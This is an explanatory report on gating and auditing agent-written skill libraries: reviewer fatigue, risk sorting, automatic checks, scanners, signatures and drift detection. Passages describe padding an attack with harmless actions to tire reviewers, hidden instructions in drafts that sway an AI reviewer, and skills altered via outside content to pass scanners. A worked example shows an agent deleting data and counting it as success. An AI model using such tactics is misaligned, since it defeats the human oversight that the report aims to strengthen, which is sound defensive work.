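Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. It also depends on the risk scores. If the scores didn't track danger, sending everything to the reviewer would be best, because even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of the dangerous actions, while the program would approve all those it didn't send. The simulation therefore supports the claim that partial review is safer than full review when the reviewer tires quickly and the program can pick out harmless cases. The first part of the curve may also be too optimistic, since few of Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command even when they were fresh. All the results come from one small set of actions, which one person labelled.

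Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. With C = 25 and a cautious program that sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the program sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. An outsider whose documents an agent turns into skills could conceivably attack a skill gate in a similar way, by supplying many harmless documents first so that the harmful draft reaches a tired reviewer.

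### An example with 40 proposals a day

The following numbers are all assumed. A company's agents propose 40 skills a day, eight of which are faulty. One reviewer has 120 minutes a day for them and never rejects a good skill. The share of faulty skills that this reviewer catches depends on the minutes t spent on each:

catch rate = 1 − e^(−t/6)

This gives 39% after three minutes, 63% after six and 86% after twelve, so each additional minute helps less than the one before.

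| Minutes per proposal | Decided per day | Good skills admitted | Faulty skills admitted | Faulty share of admitted skills | Daily growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 0.3 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 1.5 | 8.4% | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | 4.9 | 13.2% | 0 |
| No review | 40 | 32 | 8.0 | 20.0% | 0 |

At six minutes each, the reviewer decides 20 proposals a day, of which 16 are good and four are faulty. The reviewer catches about 2.5 of the faulty ones and admits the other 1.5, which make up 8.4% of everything admitted. The backlog grows by 20 a day and would fill a queue with 50 places, like OpenClaw's, in two and a half days. After that, there is no room for half of each day's drafts, and by Little's law the other half wait 2.5 days. Thorough review then delays skills and also loses the company 16 good ones every day.

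The better review speed depends on how much harm faulty skills do. Going from six minutes to three adds 16 good skills a day and 3.4 faulty ones, so it is worthwhile if an average faulty skill does less than about 4.7 times as much harm as a good one does good. Three minutes may be plenty for skills that format slides. The sales-report skill produces a wrong report every week until somebody notices, which may easily do enough harm to make six minutes the better choice.

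The company could also have the reviewer read half of the proposals for six minutes each and let the other half through unread, roughly as the company in He and colleagues' study did with a third of its code. The library would then gain 32 good skills and 5.5 faulty ones a day, a faulty share of 14.6%. This is slightly worse than reading every proposal for three minutes, because under the assumed curve the reviewer catches the most faults in the first minutes of reading.

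A different curve could reverse that result. If a reviewer needs three minutes just to read the description and open the files, a three-minute review catches nothing, and 20% of the admitted skills are faulty. Fatigue would also make the fast option worse. If the catch rate halved for the second 20 proposals of the day, the faulty share at three minutes each would rise from 13.2% to 15.0%. No study has measured how the catch rate for skills changes with review time.

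### When more reviewers would help

In this example, a second reviewer with another 120 minutes would clear the queue. The two could spend six minutes on each of the 40 proposals and admit all 32 good skills. But 8.4% of the admitted skills would still be faulty, and lowering that to 3.3% would take four reviewers. If the agents' output then doubled, the company would need eight. At He and colleagues' company, the number of reviewers grew by half while the number of pull requests roughly tripled.

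New reviewers must also know enough about the work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. A new reviewer from another department may read the sales-report skill for twelve minutes without spotting what is wrong with it.

The same problem limits the value of having two people read each draft. If their mistakes were independent, two three-minute reviews would miss 37% of the faulty skills (0.607 × 0.607), the same share as one six-minute review. If neither reviewer knows about the telephone orders, the second review does not make them more likely to catch that fault.

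Companies could also rotate reviewing among their existing staff, as Yu and colleagues suggest. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also suggests rotation, and argues that supervising automated systems for long periods weakens the skills that supervision requires. Rotation doesn't add reviewing time. It helps to the extent that fatigue and habit cause reviewers to miss problems, which the evidence above doesn't settle.

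### When slower agents would help

The company could limit its agents to 20 proposals a day. At six minutes per proposal, the reviewer would keep up on average, though bursts of proposals would still cause some waiting. If the agents chose which 20 to write at random, the company would gain nothing, because the 16 good skills that used to be stuck in the queue would never be written.

A limit helps if the agents leave out the right drafts. They could drop near-duplicates, wait until a task has come up two or three times, or combine five small corrections to one skill into a single proposal. Agents find the right skill less reliably in a large library, so some good drafts add little, and losing them does less harm than the example assumes. Waiting for a second occurrence also lets the reviewer compare two episodes. If the second export also lacks currencies in twelve rows, the gaps are harder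 to dismiss as a glitch.

### When better drafts would help

Better drafts help at every reading speed. If only two of the 40 proposals were faulty, a reviewer who spent three minutes on each would approve 38 good skills and an average of 1.2 faulty ones, so 3.1% of the approved skills would be faulty. Approving all 40 without review would raise that share to 5%, which is still lower than the 8.4% that results when the reviewer spends six minutes on each of the original drafts.

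Reviewers may pay less attention when faults become rare. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a single correct task seemed to undo the effect of a visible failure, which points in this direction, as do the early misses by Anthropic's testers. Lower attention can't cancel the gain from better drafts, because the share of faulty skills in the library would still fall even if the reviewer stopped catching anything. But the remaining faults would probably be the hardest to see. Automatic test loops, for example, wouldn't correct the deletion of telephone orders.

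Drafts can also become easier to check without becoming more correct. The sales agent could state in its proposal that it deleted twelve of 400 rows, worth 3% of revenue, to stop an error. A reviewer would see the problem in seconds. Suppose such notes let reviewers find in three minutes what used to take six. With the original eight faulty drafts a day, one reviewer could decide all 40 proposals in the same 120 minutes, admit 32 good skills, and keep the faulty share at 8.4%. This works only if the note is accurate, and the agent that writes it is the same one that mistook the rows for an error.

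## Which skills need a person, and which checks can come first

A company can save some of its reviewer's 120 minutes a day by letting low-risk skills into the library without human review. It can also run automatic checks that remove duplicates and some faulty drafts before the reviewer reads them. The evidence on these checks comes from research systems that had no human reviewer, so it is unknown how well the checks and a person work together.

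### Sorting proposals by risk

If N people rely on a faulty skill, and each of its n uses before anyone notices does harm c to each of them, the total harm is roughly N × n × c. Nobody knows these numbers when a proposal arrives, but four questions help to estimate them:

- How many people will use the skill or depend on its results? This is N.
- Can someone test the result? If so, n is likely to be small.
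- What can the skill touch? One that only changes text can usually do less harm per use than one that runs scripts, logs in with a password or sends data to an outside service.
- Can someone undo its effects? If so, c is smaller.

The following skills are invented:

| Skill | Who relies on it | What it touches | Can someone undo it? | Can someone test it? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
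| Format slides | One user | Text and layout | Yes | Yes, by looking | Automatic checks |
| Convert dates in exports | Every department | A script, on a copy | Yes | Yes, against known dates | Automatic checks, then a quick look |
| Weekly sales report | All managers | A script, on a copy | The file, but not decisions based on it | Only against the accounts | Someone who knows the orders |
| Pay supplier invoices | The whole company | Bank login, outside service | Rarely | Partly | A named person in finance |

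Existing rules tend to use fewer criteria. Merge exempts private skills from review, in effect sorting only by how widely a skill is shared. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an open library of 216,938 skills and plan to sort them mainly by what they can access or affect. They want to label skills that use administrator commands, the network, outside code or passwords, skills that destroy files, and skills that concern sensitive fields such as biosecurity. An agent in a closed test environment could then be limited to low-risk skills, while a supervised agent could use riskier ones with a person's approval. This is still only a plan, and the library has no security screening.

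Such labels would put the sales-report skill in the low-risk group, since it has no password and works on a copy. It still needs human review because managers act on its total and nobody checks that total against the accounts.

A program can check a skill's files for scripts or network calls, and the library's settings for who can load it. The other two questions require judgement, and the agent that wrote the skill is a poor judge. The sales agent would report that its result is easy to test, because the script either finishes or stops. The company would be safer setting rules by type of work, such as sending any skill that produces financial figures to a person. As in Turan's simulation, leaving some items unreviewed helps only if the sorting correctly identifies the harmless ones.

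### Removing duplicates

Sha and colleagues found that 4.5% of the skills in their library had exactly the same text as another skill. To find near-copies, they split each text into overlapping runs of five words. They measured the similarity of two skills as the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs that appear in either. With a threshold of 0.8, 11.5% of the skills had a near-copy. Almost all of these came from public sources, mostly code repositories, where people copy each other's skills. There were almost no near-copies among the skills that a language model had written from papers and documentation.

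If a company's agents all run into the same broken export, they may write many duplicate skills, but this method will miss them because the agents will describe the problem in different words. Sha and colleagues also tried seven models that compare texts by meaning. At a threshold of 0.9 on each model's own similarity scale, the models flagged 49% to 93% of the skills as near-copies. The researchers read the most similar pairs and found that the skills were related but distinct.

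Automatic removal can also discard corrections. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word skill alters five of its 96 five-word runs. The two versions together contain 101 different runs and share 91 of them, a similarity of 0.90. If someone changed "Delete the rows" to "Keep the rows" in the sales-report skill, a duplicate filter could discard the correction and keep the fault. It is therefore better to show the reviewer a near-copy as a proposed change to the existing skill.

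Another option is to prevent the agent from writing duplicate skills. HASP, the system in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026), groups similar failures, ignores any group with fewer than three, and lets the agent draft at most five skills per round. This takes none of the reviewer's time, but a useful lesson from a single failure has to wait until enough similar failures occur.

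### Test runs in an isolated environment

A faulty skill running in an isolated environment cannot reach live data or services. In HASP, each skill is a small program with two parts. One determines whether to intervene when the agent is about to act, and the other changes the action or adds a hint. HASP checks that the code is valid, that both parts are present and that the program returns the right kind of output. It also runs each program in nine made-up situations, which catches programs that crash but not ones that give bad advice.

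Badhe and colleagues make a similar distinction in their formal description of how agents acquire skills. The agent looks for the skill with the highest expected reward, but a skill must pass a pass-or-fail check before it enters the library. They want this check to prevent code errors, mismatched interfaces and excessive access rights, so a skill could pass it and still bring no reward.

Sha and colleagues tested whether skills help by comparing four models' results without skills, with skills, and with irrelevant skills of similar length, on up to about 2,000 programming and data tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of its tasks without skills, 83% with skills that a keyword search had picked from the library, and 84% with the irrelevant ones. Both kinds of skill lowered the score by about the same amount, so the extra text was probably the cause. Neither kind made a clear difference for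 the other three models.

The results were very different when the models needed information they did not have. Sha and colleagues wrote 18 questions about details such as the exact dose in a particular study. All four models scored zero without help, and between 61% and 78% when given the skill that contained the answer. The keyword search never found that skill, because it searched only titles and subject areas.

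A skill can therefore be valuable on one task and useless on another, so a company should test it on the kind of task it is meant for. However, the 18 questions didn't test whether the skills were correct. An answer counted as right if it matched the skill, so a skill that gave the wrong dose would have scored just as well.

### Scores from a language model

A language model wrote about half of SkillCenter's skills, using papers, code repositories and web pages as sources. GPT-5.2 then scored each one from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, practical usefulness and support from its source. To enter the library, a skill must score at least 3 and stay within limits on copied text and on the placeholder "not provided". Skills based on code repositories or forums also need an acceptable licence. The other half of the library came from public repositories and the ClawHub marketplace and did not go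 through any of these checks.

The minimum score removes only about 3% of the drafts. Very low scores seem to identify empty drafts. One skill that scored 2 was based on undocumented code, and its steps merely restated the code. But the score can hardly rank the rest, because 82.1% of the scored skills in the library have a score of exactly 4. Sha and colleagues have not compared the scores with human ratings, or tested in their experiments whether skills with higher scores help more.

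They also require the claims that remain in a skill to match an exact quotation from the source. This makes the claims traceable, but the source may be wrong, or the skill may draw the wrong conclusion from it. The sales agent could quote the script's error message correctly and still be wrong to delete the rows.

HASP uses a weighted score instead. A language model rates five aspects of a draft from 0 to 1. The last column shows what the sales-report skill might get from a model that recognised the deletion as completely wrong:

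| Aspect | Weight | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|
| Concept: is this a real, recurring failure? | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Trigger: does the skill start in the right situations? | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Intervention: does it solve the problem without side effects? | 0.20 | 0.0 |
| Executability: does it run? | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Validation utility: will it help on new tasks? | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.67 |

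HASP's threshold for accepting a draft skill is 0.60 if it deals with a known type of failure and 0.75 if it opens a new category. The second threshold is higher because a weak new category makes it harder to choose the right skill for every later task. Drafts between 0.42 and 0.60 go back for revision.

The sales-report skill would thus be good enough for a known type of failure, even with a zero for its central step. With perfect ratings on everything else, it would reach 0.80 and clear both thresholds. Only executability has its own minimum, 0.30. The reviewing model can also give a verdict that overrides the total, but a company that relies on weighted scores should set a minimum for a skill's content too.

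Liu, Ming and colleagues tested what happens without these checks. They trained a small model while its skill library grew, and measured its accuracy on 600 questions that required web searches:

| Checks on new skills | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Run check and model review | 60.3% |
| Run check only | 48.8% |
| Model review only | 47.2% |
| None | 36.3% |
| No new skills at all | 59.3% |

Unchecked skills did a lot of damage, and either check alone prevented only about half of it. Even with both checks, the new skills raised accuracy by only one percentage point over the original library (six of 600 questions), which could be chance. Each check's contribution is also uncertain because, according to an appendix, this type of training run skips the model review. The comparison turns whole checks on or off, so it doesn't test whether a skill scoring 0.9 is more useful than one scoring 0.6.

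### Rules for changing existing skills

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about evidence instead of a minimum score. After each task, the system divides the agent's work into subtasks, each with one goal. It records whether each subtask succeeded, how that was determined, and whether the success came from a skill or from something the agent worked out itself. Only successful subtasks with a reusable discovery can change the library.

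The system then merges discoveries that support the same change. If they extend a skill the agent used, it makes the smallest edit the evidence justifies. If they describe a separate ability, it creates a new skill. It changes nothing if the evidence is weak or the library already covers the point.

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested the system with three models on two sets of programming tasks. The agents started with an empty skill library and added to it as they worked. In all six comparisons, they scored 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points higher than they did without skills. A simpler method that turned finished tasks into skills without these rules helped in some cases, but it lowered the scores of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, on both sets.

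The rules may not be the only reason for the results, because SkillsVote also uses a separate agent to choose skills before each task. On the hardest command-line tasks, giving agents the whole library without this selection hurt performance more than it helped, while with selection the gains and losses balanced out. So the rules had let in skills that hurt performance on at least some tasks.

Requiring success also has a drawback when success is hard to judge. The sales agent's workaround counts as a success because the script finished. If a manager later complains that the total is too low, the complaint can help with diagnosis, but the skill can't change until the agent completes the task in a better way. A company with such rules should let a person correct or switch off a skill without waiting for a successful example.

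### Scanners and false alarms

In one firm's own test, 269 of 276 serious scanner findings were false alarms, so someone who investigated every serious finding would have checked about 39 for each real one. In the same test, 9 of 10 planted bad skills were blocked. That is encouraging, but with only ten skills, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

Independent evidence also suggests that scanners make many mistakes. The three scanners in *After the Party* disagreed on 38% of the skills they all covered, so at least one was probably wrong in each of those cases.

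When dangerous skills are rare, a scanner's false alarms outnumber its correct ones. Suppose that five of 1,000 drafts are dangerous, and that a scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A company that rejected every flagged draft would stop four or five dangerous skills and lose about 50 harmless ones.

It is better to send flagged drafts to a person than to block them automatically. With 40 proposals a day, a 5% false-alarm rate adds about two drafts to review. Some findings, such as a password written out in the text, are clear enough for an automatic block. Scanners can be evaded, so a clean result doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

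### The sales-report skill at each check

Nobody has run the invented sales-report skill through these systems, but their rules suggest what would happen:

| Check | What it would find | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate removal | No similar skill in the library | Pass |
| Run check | The script finishes and writes a file | Pass |
| Test run, graded on whether a report appears | More finished reports than without the skill | Pass |
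| Test run, graded against the accounts | A total that is 3% too low | Fail |
| SkillCenter's score | Clear steps and no placeholders | Pass, probably with a 4 |
| HASP's score | A recurring problem and a working fix | Pass |
| SkillsVote's rules | A successful, reusable workaround | Pass |
| Scanner | No password or dangerous command | Pass |

The comparison with the accounts catches this fault because it uses information from outside the episode that produced the skill. The other checks cover only the text, whether the script runs, or the agent's own idea of success, so adding more of them would do little to catch it.

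For a recurring financial report, a person has to recognize that the accounts are the right standard to check against. They could then set up the comparison once and apply it to every later version of the skill. That may be a better use of an hour than reading a dozen drafts for five minutes each.

### The 40 proposals after early checks

In the earlier example, agents propose 32 good and eight faulty skills a day, and one reviewer has 120 minutes to read them. Suppose 12 of the good proposals are duplicates, and automatic checks remove these along with four of the faulty ones. The reviewer then has five minutes for each of the remaining 24 proposals. Under the same assumed curve, the reviewer catches 57% of the remaining faults and admits 1.7 faulty skills. All 20 distinct good skills enter the library the same day.

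| Early checks remove | Proposals left | Minutes for each | Faulty skills admitted | Faulty share, not counting duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 19.5% |
| 12 duplicates | 28 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| 4 faulty proposals | 36 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 10.3% |
| Both | 24 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 8.0% |

Removing duplicate proposals before human review helps only by giving the reviewer more time for the others. Removing faulty proposals helps more, because it also prevents the reviewer from approving them by mistake.

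The example assumes that the remaining faults are as easy to spot as the ones the checks removed. In practice, automatic checks would probably catch crashes and missing sections but miss mistakes like the deleted telephone orders. If the reviewer caught only half as many of these harder faults, the faulty share would be 12.5%. The example also assumes that the checks never reject a distinct good skill, which is optimistic because scanners often raise false alarms.

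The company could go further and let the eight lowest-risk proposals in without human review. Suppose one of them is faulty. The reviewer then has 7.5 minutes for each of the other 16 and admits 0.9 faulty skills from this riskier group, compared with 1.3 before. The total number of faulty skills rises from 1.7 to 1.9 because the faulty low-risk skill gets in unreviewed. This is worthwhile if a fault in a payment skill does much more harm than one in a slide template.

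### The case for dropping routine human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people should no longer have to review most software changes. Other AI agents would review them, and people would step in only when a change is high-risk or an agent reports uncertainty. The paper is about code and presents no new data, but its argument could also apply to skills. The argument rests on three claims.

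One argument for agent review is that agents can do everything human reviewers do, faster and at lower cost. Monperrus points out that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and often miss deep errors in logic. In about two years, agents went from fixing under 2% of the problems in a standard software benchmark to more than 70%. But that benchmark measures how well agents repair a known problem and checks the result with tests, while a reviewer of the sales-report skill has to notice a problem that nobody has reported.

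Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may overlook the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both use related models. He suggests using several different models, or specialised ones for security. This works for faults that at least some models can detect. If each of three models independently catches 60% of such faults, together they miss only 6.4%. But if a quarter of all faults depend on facts that aren't available to any model, such as what an empty currency field means, the three miss about 30% overall, and adding a fourth model reduces that only to about 27%.

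Hidden instructions in a draft could cause an AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus counts this as a new kind of risk with no complete defence. Skills are exposed to it because an agent may write one from a customer's email or a web page that contains such instructions.

His second claim is that human review of AI-written work gives false assurance and cannot keep up. He argues that agents write convincing code faster than people can check it, so people approve whatever looks right. The studies of code review and permission prompts support part of this. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people repaired 39% of the silent defects in code that had passed its automatic checks. If reviewers have too much to read, a company can give them less, as in the example with 24 proposals.

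Monperrus also claims that the benefits of human review no longer justify the time it takes. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working time on it, and changes often wait more than a day. He expects the benefits to shrink as AI reviewers improve. His claim depends on how many faults people still catch after an AI review, but he doesn't measure this.

In the example with 24 proposals, the reviewer stops 2.3 faulty skills in 120 minutes, or one every 53 minutes. Review is worthwhile if the average faulty skill would do more harm than 53 minutes of the reviewer's time is worth. A bad slide template probably does less harm than that, but a sales report that is wrong every week almost certainly does more.

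Even Monperrus would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. These include a large share of agent-written skills, because a skill often turns one person's preference or one department's custom into a rule. The user or the company should decide, for example, whether a sales report includes cancelled orders or whether an agent may email customers without asking. A model can flag these choices, but someone has to supply the answers.

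These cases are hard to recognise. Under Monperrus's proposal, an agent asks for help when it is uncertain. The sales agent wasn't uncertain, since deleting the rows had fixed the error. Rules based on the type of work would send its draft to a person anyway.

Monperrus also considers the objection that automatic approval leaves nobody to answer for harm, when laws and company rules often assume that a named person made the decision. He replies that companies should deal with ethical questions when they set requirements and when they monitor the finished product. But agent-written skills usually have no requirements stage, because the agent drafts them after a task requested for another reason. Approval may be the first time anyone can say what the procedure should achieve.

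A name on an approval does little good if that person never read the skill. For low-risk skills, a company could make someone responsible for the automatic rules instead of for each decision. For skills that handle payments or published figures, it makes more sense to name the person who approves the skill and give them enough time to read it.

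## How to check an approved skill again

An approval applies to one version of a skill, as a reviewer read it on a particular day. Afterwards the agent may edit the file, the web shop may change its export, or the managers may stop needing the report. An audit of a single approved skill therefore has three questions to answer:

1. Is the live text the approved text?
2. Does the skill still work?
3. Should it still exist?

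A program can answer the first question in under a second by comparing fingerprints. The second requires test runs, and the third usually requires someone who knows the work. The first two concern drift, which is any change since approval in what the skill says or does. A skill that was wrong when it was approved, like the sales report, can stay wrong for years without drifting.

### Comparing the live text with the approved text

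The gate can compute a content hash, or fingerprint, of every file in the skill's folder at approval and store the hashes with the decision. An auditor later recomputes them. If they all match, the files have not changed since approval.

The record has to include the list of file names, or the auditor will miss a script added later. It also has to be stored where the agent cannot write, since an agent that can change both the skill and the stored hash can hide an edit without meaning to. A hash shows only that something changed, so the auditor also needs a copy of the approved text to see what changed.

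Many changes will be harmless maintenance. In OpenClaw's default mode, for example, a daily "skill diet" picks one skill whose main text exceeds 12 KB and moves sections that only some tasks need into separate files. A second model call compares the old and new versions rule by rule, and OpenClaw leaves the skill unchanged if the comparison still finds a dropped, weakened or added rule after one repair attempt. No person reads the new version before it goes live. Its hash no longer matches the approved one, so an auditor has to read the differences to find out whether the skill's meaning has changed.

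### What Hermes records

Hermes keeps an install record for skills that users install from marketplaces or web addresses. According to Nous Research, the record holds the source address, the content hash, the scanner's version and findings, and the time. One command rescans all these skills for dangerous patterns, and another compares the recorded source with what the publisher offers now. After an update, a company can use the recorded scanner version to find skills that only an older scanner has cleared.

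Neither command covers skills that the agent wrote itself. For those, Hermes keeps a ledger of every change made through its own tools and commands, according to Nous Research's *Curator*. Each entry contains the hashes of the affected files before and after the change, who made the change (the agent, the background process or the user) and, if known, the session that triggered it. An auditor could compare the hashes from the time of approval with those of the live files. A mismatch between the live files and the latest entry would suggest that someone or something edited them another way, such as in a text editor.

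The ledger can be incomplete, though, because Hermes applies a change even if it fails to write the entry, and it drops the oldest entries once the file exceeds 5 MB. "Pinning" an approved skill prevents the agent from deleting it but not from rewriting it, so it may protect the skill less than users expect.

An agent's edits can also block updates to installed skills. Hermes' background review may patch a skill that came from a marketplace. Hermes then treats the skill as locally modified, and its update command skips it to avoid overwriting the patch. If the publisher later corrects a dangerous instruction, the user doesn't get the correction unless they force the update.

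### Signed skills

A signature is harder to fake than a stored hash. The publisher computes it from the files with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public certificate. Someone who alters the skill cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

NVIDIA signs the skills that its product teams publish. *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature, a separate file, covers the whole folder because scripts and reference files need review as much as SKILL.md does. NVIDIA's *release checklist* tells teams to sign the exact folder that passed review and to verify the published copy before announcing it. Each skill also comes with a published "skill card" that names an owner, the intended users, the known risks and what has been done about them, and the type of output.

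NVIDIA's process is for official releases, but a company could sign agent-written skills in the same way. It would sign each skill with its own key at approval and let agents load only skills with a valid signature. If an agent later patched a skill, the skill would be unusable until a person had approved and signed the new version, so the company would lose quick self-repair. The method also works only if agents have no access to the company's key. Even then, a signature on the sales-report skill would guarantee only that the instruction to delete rows has not changed since approval.

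### Changes that leave the text alone

A skill can behave differently even if none of the files in its folder change. It may link to a web page that someone rewrites, install a package that has a new version, or call a service that now returns its data in another format. The model that reads the skill may also change, and a newer model might follow a bad step every time where the older one often skipped it.

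Some of these changes are deliberate. Jiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can manipulate the conditions around a skill without touching the skill itself. In June 2026, a security firm showed that a skill judged clean can change through outside content, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues found that hardly any systems looked for such drift before it caused a failure. Researchers have since proposed ways to detect it earlier. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that extracts a skill's testable assumptions about its surroundings, such as "this address exists" or "this package has this function", and tests them. SkillGuard first separates what the skill depends on from what it merely mentions. If the sales-report skill downloads its export from one address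 and mentions an old address in a note, only a change to the download address matters. A failed assumption also shows which line needs repair, so nobody has to rewrite the whole skill.

In a preregistered study of 49 real skills, 86% of SkillGuard's drift reports were correct by a conservative count. That figure doesn't show how much drift the program missed.

Drift that causes no error is harder to notice. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) deals with skills that explain how to use a particular piece of software. After a new release, such a skill may recommend an outdated method that still runs, so there is no error log to prompt a repair. The paper therefore uses the release's official list of code changes to work out which skills are affected, and updates only those.

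Neither method would help with a change to an unwritten convention. If staff began to leave the currency field empty for cancelled orders as well as telephone orders, the export would have the same columns as before, and every assumption a program could test would still hold.

### Testing with and without the skill

An auditor can check whether a skill still works by comparing the agent's results with and without it, as the benchmarks did. NVIDIA makes this comparison before publishing a skill and reports the difference in correctness, security, discoverability, effectiveness and efficiency. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends that companies require such tests before approval, both with the skill alone and alongside the others in the library. A company that keeps these tests can run them again at later audits. The tests alongside other skills go out of date fastest, because each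 new skill in the library is another one the agent could choose by mistake.

The test needs repeating both with and without the skill. Suppose that at approval, the agent succeeded in 45% of attempts without the skill and in 70% with it. A year later, with a new model, it still succeeds in 70% with the skill. If the new model succeeds in 68% of attempts without it, the skill has become nearly useless. If the results were instead 45% without the skill and 50% with it, the skill would need repair.

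### How many runs a test needs

Agents' results vary from run to run, so a small test can easily mislead. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (in either direction), and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the success rates are p₁ without the skill and p₂ with it, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

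The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Success without the skill | Success with it | Runs in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | about 21 |
| 45% | 70% | about 58 |
| 60% | 70% | about 350 |

The number of runs required rises steeply as the difference shrinks, because the formula squares the difference. A rise from 60% to 70% is a respectable effect for a skill, and detecting it takes 700 runs in total. It would take more than 13 years to use the weekly sales report that many times, so a company would have to run the test on old exports or invented ones.

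The runs also have to be independent. Attempting ten tasks 35 times each gives 350 runs, but they measure how the skill does on those ten tasks and may be a poor guide to how it does on others.

Using the same tasks in both arms can reduce the number. Some tasks are easy and others hard, and this variation obscures the effect of the skill when each arm gets different tasks. If the agent attempts every task once with the skill and once without, only the tasks on which the two results differ carry information about the skill. Let d be the share of such tasks. The number of tasks needed is then about

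n = 7.85 × [d − (p₂ − p₁)²] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose the skill turns failure into success on 15% of tasks and success into failure on 5%. The success rate again rises by ten points, but d is 0.20, so the test needs about 150 tasks, or 300 runs instead of 700. This saving requires the result to depend largely on the task. If two attempts at the same task were no more alike than attempts at different tasks, d would be 0.46 and the formula would again give about 350 tasks.

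Few companies will do even 300 runs for an ordinary skill, and they often don't need to. One run is enough to find a fault that appears every time, provided someone knows the right answer. For the sales report, a company could keep an old export and the correct total from the accounts, and have the agent rebuild the report from that export at each audit. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it. Large comparisons are worthwhile when a skill's benefit is in doubt and many people use it.

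### Skills that retire through disuse

Both Hermes and OpenClaw have a curator, a background process that tidies the library. Each removes skills that nobody uses.

Hermes's curator marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, although one passage in its documentation still gives 30 and 90 days. By default, the curator runs at most once a week, when the agent is idle. It skips pinned skills and those that a scheduled job refers to. It never deletes a skill by itself, and the user can restore an archived one with a single command. The curator can also have a model read the skills and merge or repair them, but this step is off by default.

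By default, Hermes' curator manages only the skills that the background review created. A skill that the agent writes during a conversation counts as the user's own, and the curator leaves it alone until the user hands it over. In an example in Nous Research's documentation, the curator manages 43 skills and does not manage the other 112.

OpenClaw archives a learned skill after 30 days if no agent has read it and nobody has viewed or changed it in that time. This cleanup runs only in "auto" mode, so users who chose "propose" mode to review what the agent learns must clear out old skills themselves.

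OpenClaw has changed this rule more than once. In July, it marked skills as stale after 30 days and archived them after 90. By September, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway methods*, it had dropped age limits. A weekly review by a model replaced them, and OpenClaw's *Collection review* stated that a lack of recent use never justified removing a skill. By late November, OpenClaw had dropped the weekly review, and the 30-day limit was in force again.

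The September rule had some merit. A skill for quarterly tax filings goes unused for three months at a time, so a 30-day limit archives it before each filing unless a schedule or a pin protects it. The agent then has to work out the procedure again, possibly with new mistakes. But unused skills make it harder for an agent to find the right one, and archiving is easy to reverse.

A faulty skill that nobody uses does almost no harm, so retiring skills for disuse is close to the opposite of the safeguard a company needs. The sales-report skill runs every Monday and never goes more than seven days without use, so both curators will keep it for as long as the company wants the report, even if it has a fault.

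Other systems retire skills for failing:

| System | When it withdraws a skill | The weekly sales-report skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 30 days without use | Stays |
| OpenClaw, "auto" mode | 30 days without activity | Stays |
| SkillOps | It is obsolete or fails consistently | Stays, because the script always finishes |
| Unbrowse | A service it calls has stopped working | Stays, because the export still downloads |

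*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes Unbrowse, a marketplace of skills that call the internal interfaces of websites. Every six hours, a program tests the calls that only read data. It compares the structure of each response with the documentation and flags the call for another check if fields have disappeared or changed type. A skill whose calls have failed disappears from search results until it passes verification again. In SkillOps, Song and colleagues use the success and failure rates from the agent's own logs. Failed tests and logged failures are both better evidence of a fault than disuse is, but a silent fault produces neither.

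Whether a skill should still exist depends partly on whether the company still needs it. The managers may have switched to a live dashboard and stopped reading the Monday report, while the scheduled job keeps producing it and the usage count keeps rising. Only a person can find that out, and they need to know whom to ask, which is a good reason to record an owner for every approved skill, as NVIDIA's skill card does.

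### When to check a skill again

Checking every skill in full each month would use up the reviewer's time, so most checks are better tied to events. In the table, "documented" means that a product performs the step or its maker recommends it, "research" means that a paper proposes it, and "inference" means that it follows from the evidence above but has no source of its own.

| Event | What to check | Basis |
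|---|---|---|
| The skill's text changes | The differences, and a new scan | Documented in part: Hermes rescans skills stored in a project's folder when their hash changes |
| The publisher changes an installed skill | The new version | Documented: Hermes' check command |
| A service changes the structure of its answers | The steps that use it | Documented: Unbrowse |
| Software that the skill explains has a new release | The affected instructions | Research: *Repo2Skill-Evo* |
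| The company switches to a new model | Success with and without the skill | Inference |
| A similar skill enters the library | Which of the two the agent loads | Inference, from Anthropic's advice on tests before approval |
| More people get the skill, or the agent gets wider access | The original decision, since a fault would now do more harm | Inference |
| Someone complains about a result | The result, against a source outside the skill | Inference |
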